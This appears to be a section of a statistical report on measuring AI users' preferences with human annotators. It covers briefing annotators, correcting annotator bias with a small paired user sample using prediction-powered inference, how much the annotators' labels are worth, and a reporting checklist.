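Briefing annotators with the user's own words is safer than using an AI system's summary. When Zhang and colleagues had a model extract facts about users from real conversations, it tended to infer more than the conversations supported. For instance, it concluded from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In a small test, having a second model flag doubtful facts for revision raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. Users also have to agree to share this information, and some of the most useful details will be private.

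None of these studies briefed human annotators and compared their choices with the real user's, so a developer should test a briefing before paying for it on every item. The developer would show the user's note to a randomly chosen half of the annotators. A standard test would need about 1,400 judgments from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement with users from 65% to 70%.

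### Correcting an average with a small paired sample

Even well-briefed annotators will keep some biases. If users have judged some of the same items, the developer can estimate the bias and subtract it from the annotators' average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a few real measurements with many machine predictions. The arithmetic is the same if the predictions come from annotators.

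Take the earlier example in which annotators chose the long answer in 65% of pairs and users in 50%. Suppose a developer has annotators' choices on 20,000 pairs, and both users' and annotators' choices on another 500. The full correction is:

corrected share = annotators' share on the 20,000 + (users' share on the 500 − annotators' share on the 500)

The rates in the 500 pairs will differ a little from the long-run rates by chance. Suppose users chose the long answer in 48% of the pairs and annotators in 62%. The annotators' rate is 14 points too high, so the developer subtracts 14 points from their overall rate of 65% and estimates that users would choose the long answer 51% of the time.

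This removes the bias on average but adds noise. The standard error, which is the typical size of an estimate's chance error, comes from:

(standard error)² = variance of annotators' choices ÷ 20,000 + variance of (user's choice − annotator's choice) ÷ 500

With each long choice counted as 1 and each short choice as 0, this is 0.2275 ÷ 20,000 + 0.3275 ÷ 500, which gives a standard error of 0.026. The 500 users' choices have a variance of 0.25, so their average alone has a standard error of 0.022. The developer would therefore get a more precise answer by ignoring the annotators. Users and annotators disagreed on 35% of pairs, so the difference between their choices varies more than the users' choices do. When the two sets of choices have about the same variance, the full correction is more precise than the users' own average only if the correlation between the two sets is above about 0.5,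 and here it is 0.31.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the annotators' information a weight:

weighted estimate = users' share on the 500 + weight × (annotators' share on the 20,000 − annotators' share on the 500)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the annotators. The best weight for an average is:

weight = covariance of users' and annotators' choices ÷ (variance of annotators' choices × (1 + 500 ÷ 20,000))

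In the example, this is 0.075 ÷ (0.2275 × 1.025), or about 0.32. Annotators chose the long answer in 62% of the 500 pairs and 65% of the 20,000, which suggests that the 500 happened to include slightly fewer appealing long answers. The developer therefore raises the users' 48% by about a third of that three-point gap, to 49%.

| Estimate of how often users choose the long answer | Standard error | 95% margin of error | Average bias |
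|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators alone, 20,000 pairs | 0.003 | ±0.7 points | 15 points too high |
| Users alone, 500 pairs | 0.022 | ±4.4 points | None |
| Full correction | 0.026 | ±5.1 points | None |
| Best-weighted correction | 0.021 | ±4.2 points | Close to none |

The annotators' own figure is by far the most precise but also the most misleading. The best-weighted correction is only slightly better than asking only the 500 users.

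### How much the annotators' labels are worth

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for planning such a study. In this example it becomes:

users the 500 are worth = 500 ÷ (1 − correlation² × 20,000 ÷ 20,500)

The table applies it to different correlations between users' and annotators' choices, always with 500 users and 20,000 further labels from annotators.

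| Correlation | Correlation squared | Users the 500 are worth | Annotator labels per extra user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.10 | 553 | 375 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 621 | 165 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 820 | 63 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1,331 | 24 |

At the correlation in the example, adding 20,000 annotator labels helps about as much as asking 53 more users. That may be enough reason to use labels that already exist, but it would be a very poor reason to buy new ones. At a correlation of 0.8, the same 20,000 labels would make the 500 users as informative as 1,331. More labels would add little, since even an unlimited supply would raise that figure only to 1,389.

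Annotators may not be able to reach a correlation of 0.8 when the task is to choose between two replies. On the most favourable reading of the repeat test with ChatGPT users, a perfect annotator would match a user's recorded choice 80% of the time, because users are inconsistent. If users choose each option equally often, 80% agreement means a correlation of 0.6, and the 500 users would then count as about 770. Scores that average several ratings can reach higher correlations because they contain less noise.

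Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb for AI judges that the correction is worthwhile when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The example falls well below 0.2. So do the ratings from outsiders who judged chatbot conversations as if they were the users, which had correlations with users' liking of 0.14 and 0.35 (0.02 and 0.12 when squared). Partners' reports on the physical effects of multiple sclerosis, with a correlation of 0.86 (0.74 when squared), would be well above 0.4.

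*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) makes the more optimistic argument that even a modest correlation reduces the number of human reviews needed. The first row of the table shows that this is mathematically true, but the saving can be too small to pay for the labels. A weak correlation is easier to tolerate with AI judges because they cost far less than annotators.

The developer also has to estimate the correlation from a pilot study, and an overestimate leaves the main study too small. A developer who expected a squared correlation of 0.4 and got 0.1 would have planned for the equivalent of 820 users and ended up with 553.

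*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a real case of this weakness, in which an AI model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's and the weighted correction barely improved on using the human labels alone. The researchers did much better with a filter that identified the comparisons where the model tended to agree with people. A developer could similarly use annotators' labels for the kinds of requests where their judgments closely match users', such as checking code, and rely on users for the rest.

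The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In simulations, Arawjo found that several common measures of agreement were most misleading when human and AI scores agreed almost perfectly. At that level, a test on the uncorrected AI scores was most likely to report a difference that did not exist. This is probably because a very consistent judge's scores have little noise, so even a small bias can produce a significant result. In one demonstration, an AI judge in "substantial agreement" with people would have led a researcher to publish a false finding.

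### What the correction cannot fix

The method assumes that the 500 pairs are a random sample of the same requests as the 20,000. In the earlier example, the annotators' overall average was right because their opposite 25-point biases on programming and health cancelled out. If all 500 users who volunteered were programmers, the full correction would make that average 25 points too low. A developer who suspects such differences should recruit users for each kind of request and correct each kind separately.

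The correction also treats users' choices as the truth. If users overrate replies that flatter them, the corrected average for those replies will also be too high. For a question that users can't answer well, such as whether a legal deadline is right, the small sample should come from experts instead. If the 500 choices come from 50 people who made ten each, they contain less information than choices from 500 different people, so the formulas above will give margins too narrow.

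Correcting an average doesn't correct the individual labels used to train a reward model. The developer learns that annotators choose long answers about 15 points too often, plus or minus about five, but not which choices were wrong. The developer can still use this estimate to reduce the reward model's bonus for length, then check the result against new choices from users.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend the weighted correction from averages to statistical models by applying it to the loss minimised in training. This would work for a simple Bradley-Terry model that predicts choices from a few features, such as length and number of citations. Their experiments cover averages, odds ratios and ordinary regressions, and none trains a neural reward model.

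### A reporting checklist

Lapin and colleagues used their review to write a checklist for studies that use proxies, from design to publication. Eight of the 39 guidance sources they reviewed did not mention proxies, and only 12 specified whose viewpoint a proxy should take.

Two of the items are easy to overlook in AI feedback. The first is to use the same proxy throughout a study where possible, since people have different standards. If a developer changes its annotators between two versions of a chatbot, a rise in ratings may come from the new annotators. The second is to set rules for when a proxy's answer may replace a missing self-report. The instructions for DEMQOL, the dementia questionnaire, forbid replacing a patient's missing score with a proxy's. A developer who fills gaps in users' ratings with annotators' labels should at least mark which ratings came from annotators.

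The table adapts the checklist to AI feedback. The examples continue the study of long and short answers and include some invented details. A report should also include the measures of agreement and bias described earlier.

| Stage | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Why annotators judged replies instead of users | Only 500 users agreed to compare replies |
| Design | How the developer chose annotators, and what they have in common with users | 60 contractors, all regular chatbot users, with no medical or legal training |
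| Design | What annotators judged, and how much of it they could see in the text | Overall preference, which depends partly on the user's purpose |
| Collection | The exact question and the viewpoint annotators took | "Which reply would this user choose?" |
| Collection | What annotators knew about the user | The full conversation and a one-line note on purpose |
| Collection | Whether the same annotators judged every version | Yes, except for four who left |
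| Analysis | Whether annotators' labels ever replaced users' ratings | Never; the dataset marks the source of each label |
| Analysis | How the developer corrected for bias | Best-weighted correction, with a weight of 0.32 and a correlation of 0.31 |
| Analysis | Results with and without annotators' labels | 49% of choices favour long answers with them, 48% without |
| Interpretation | Which way any remaining bias probably runs | Towards long answers in the uncorrected training labels |
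| Interpretation | Which users and requests the paired sample missed | People with private or distressing questions |
| Publication | Separate results for users and annotators | Users chose the long answer in 48% of the shared pairs, annotators in 62% |
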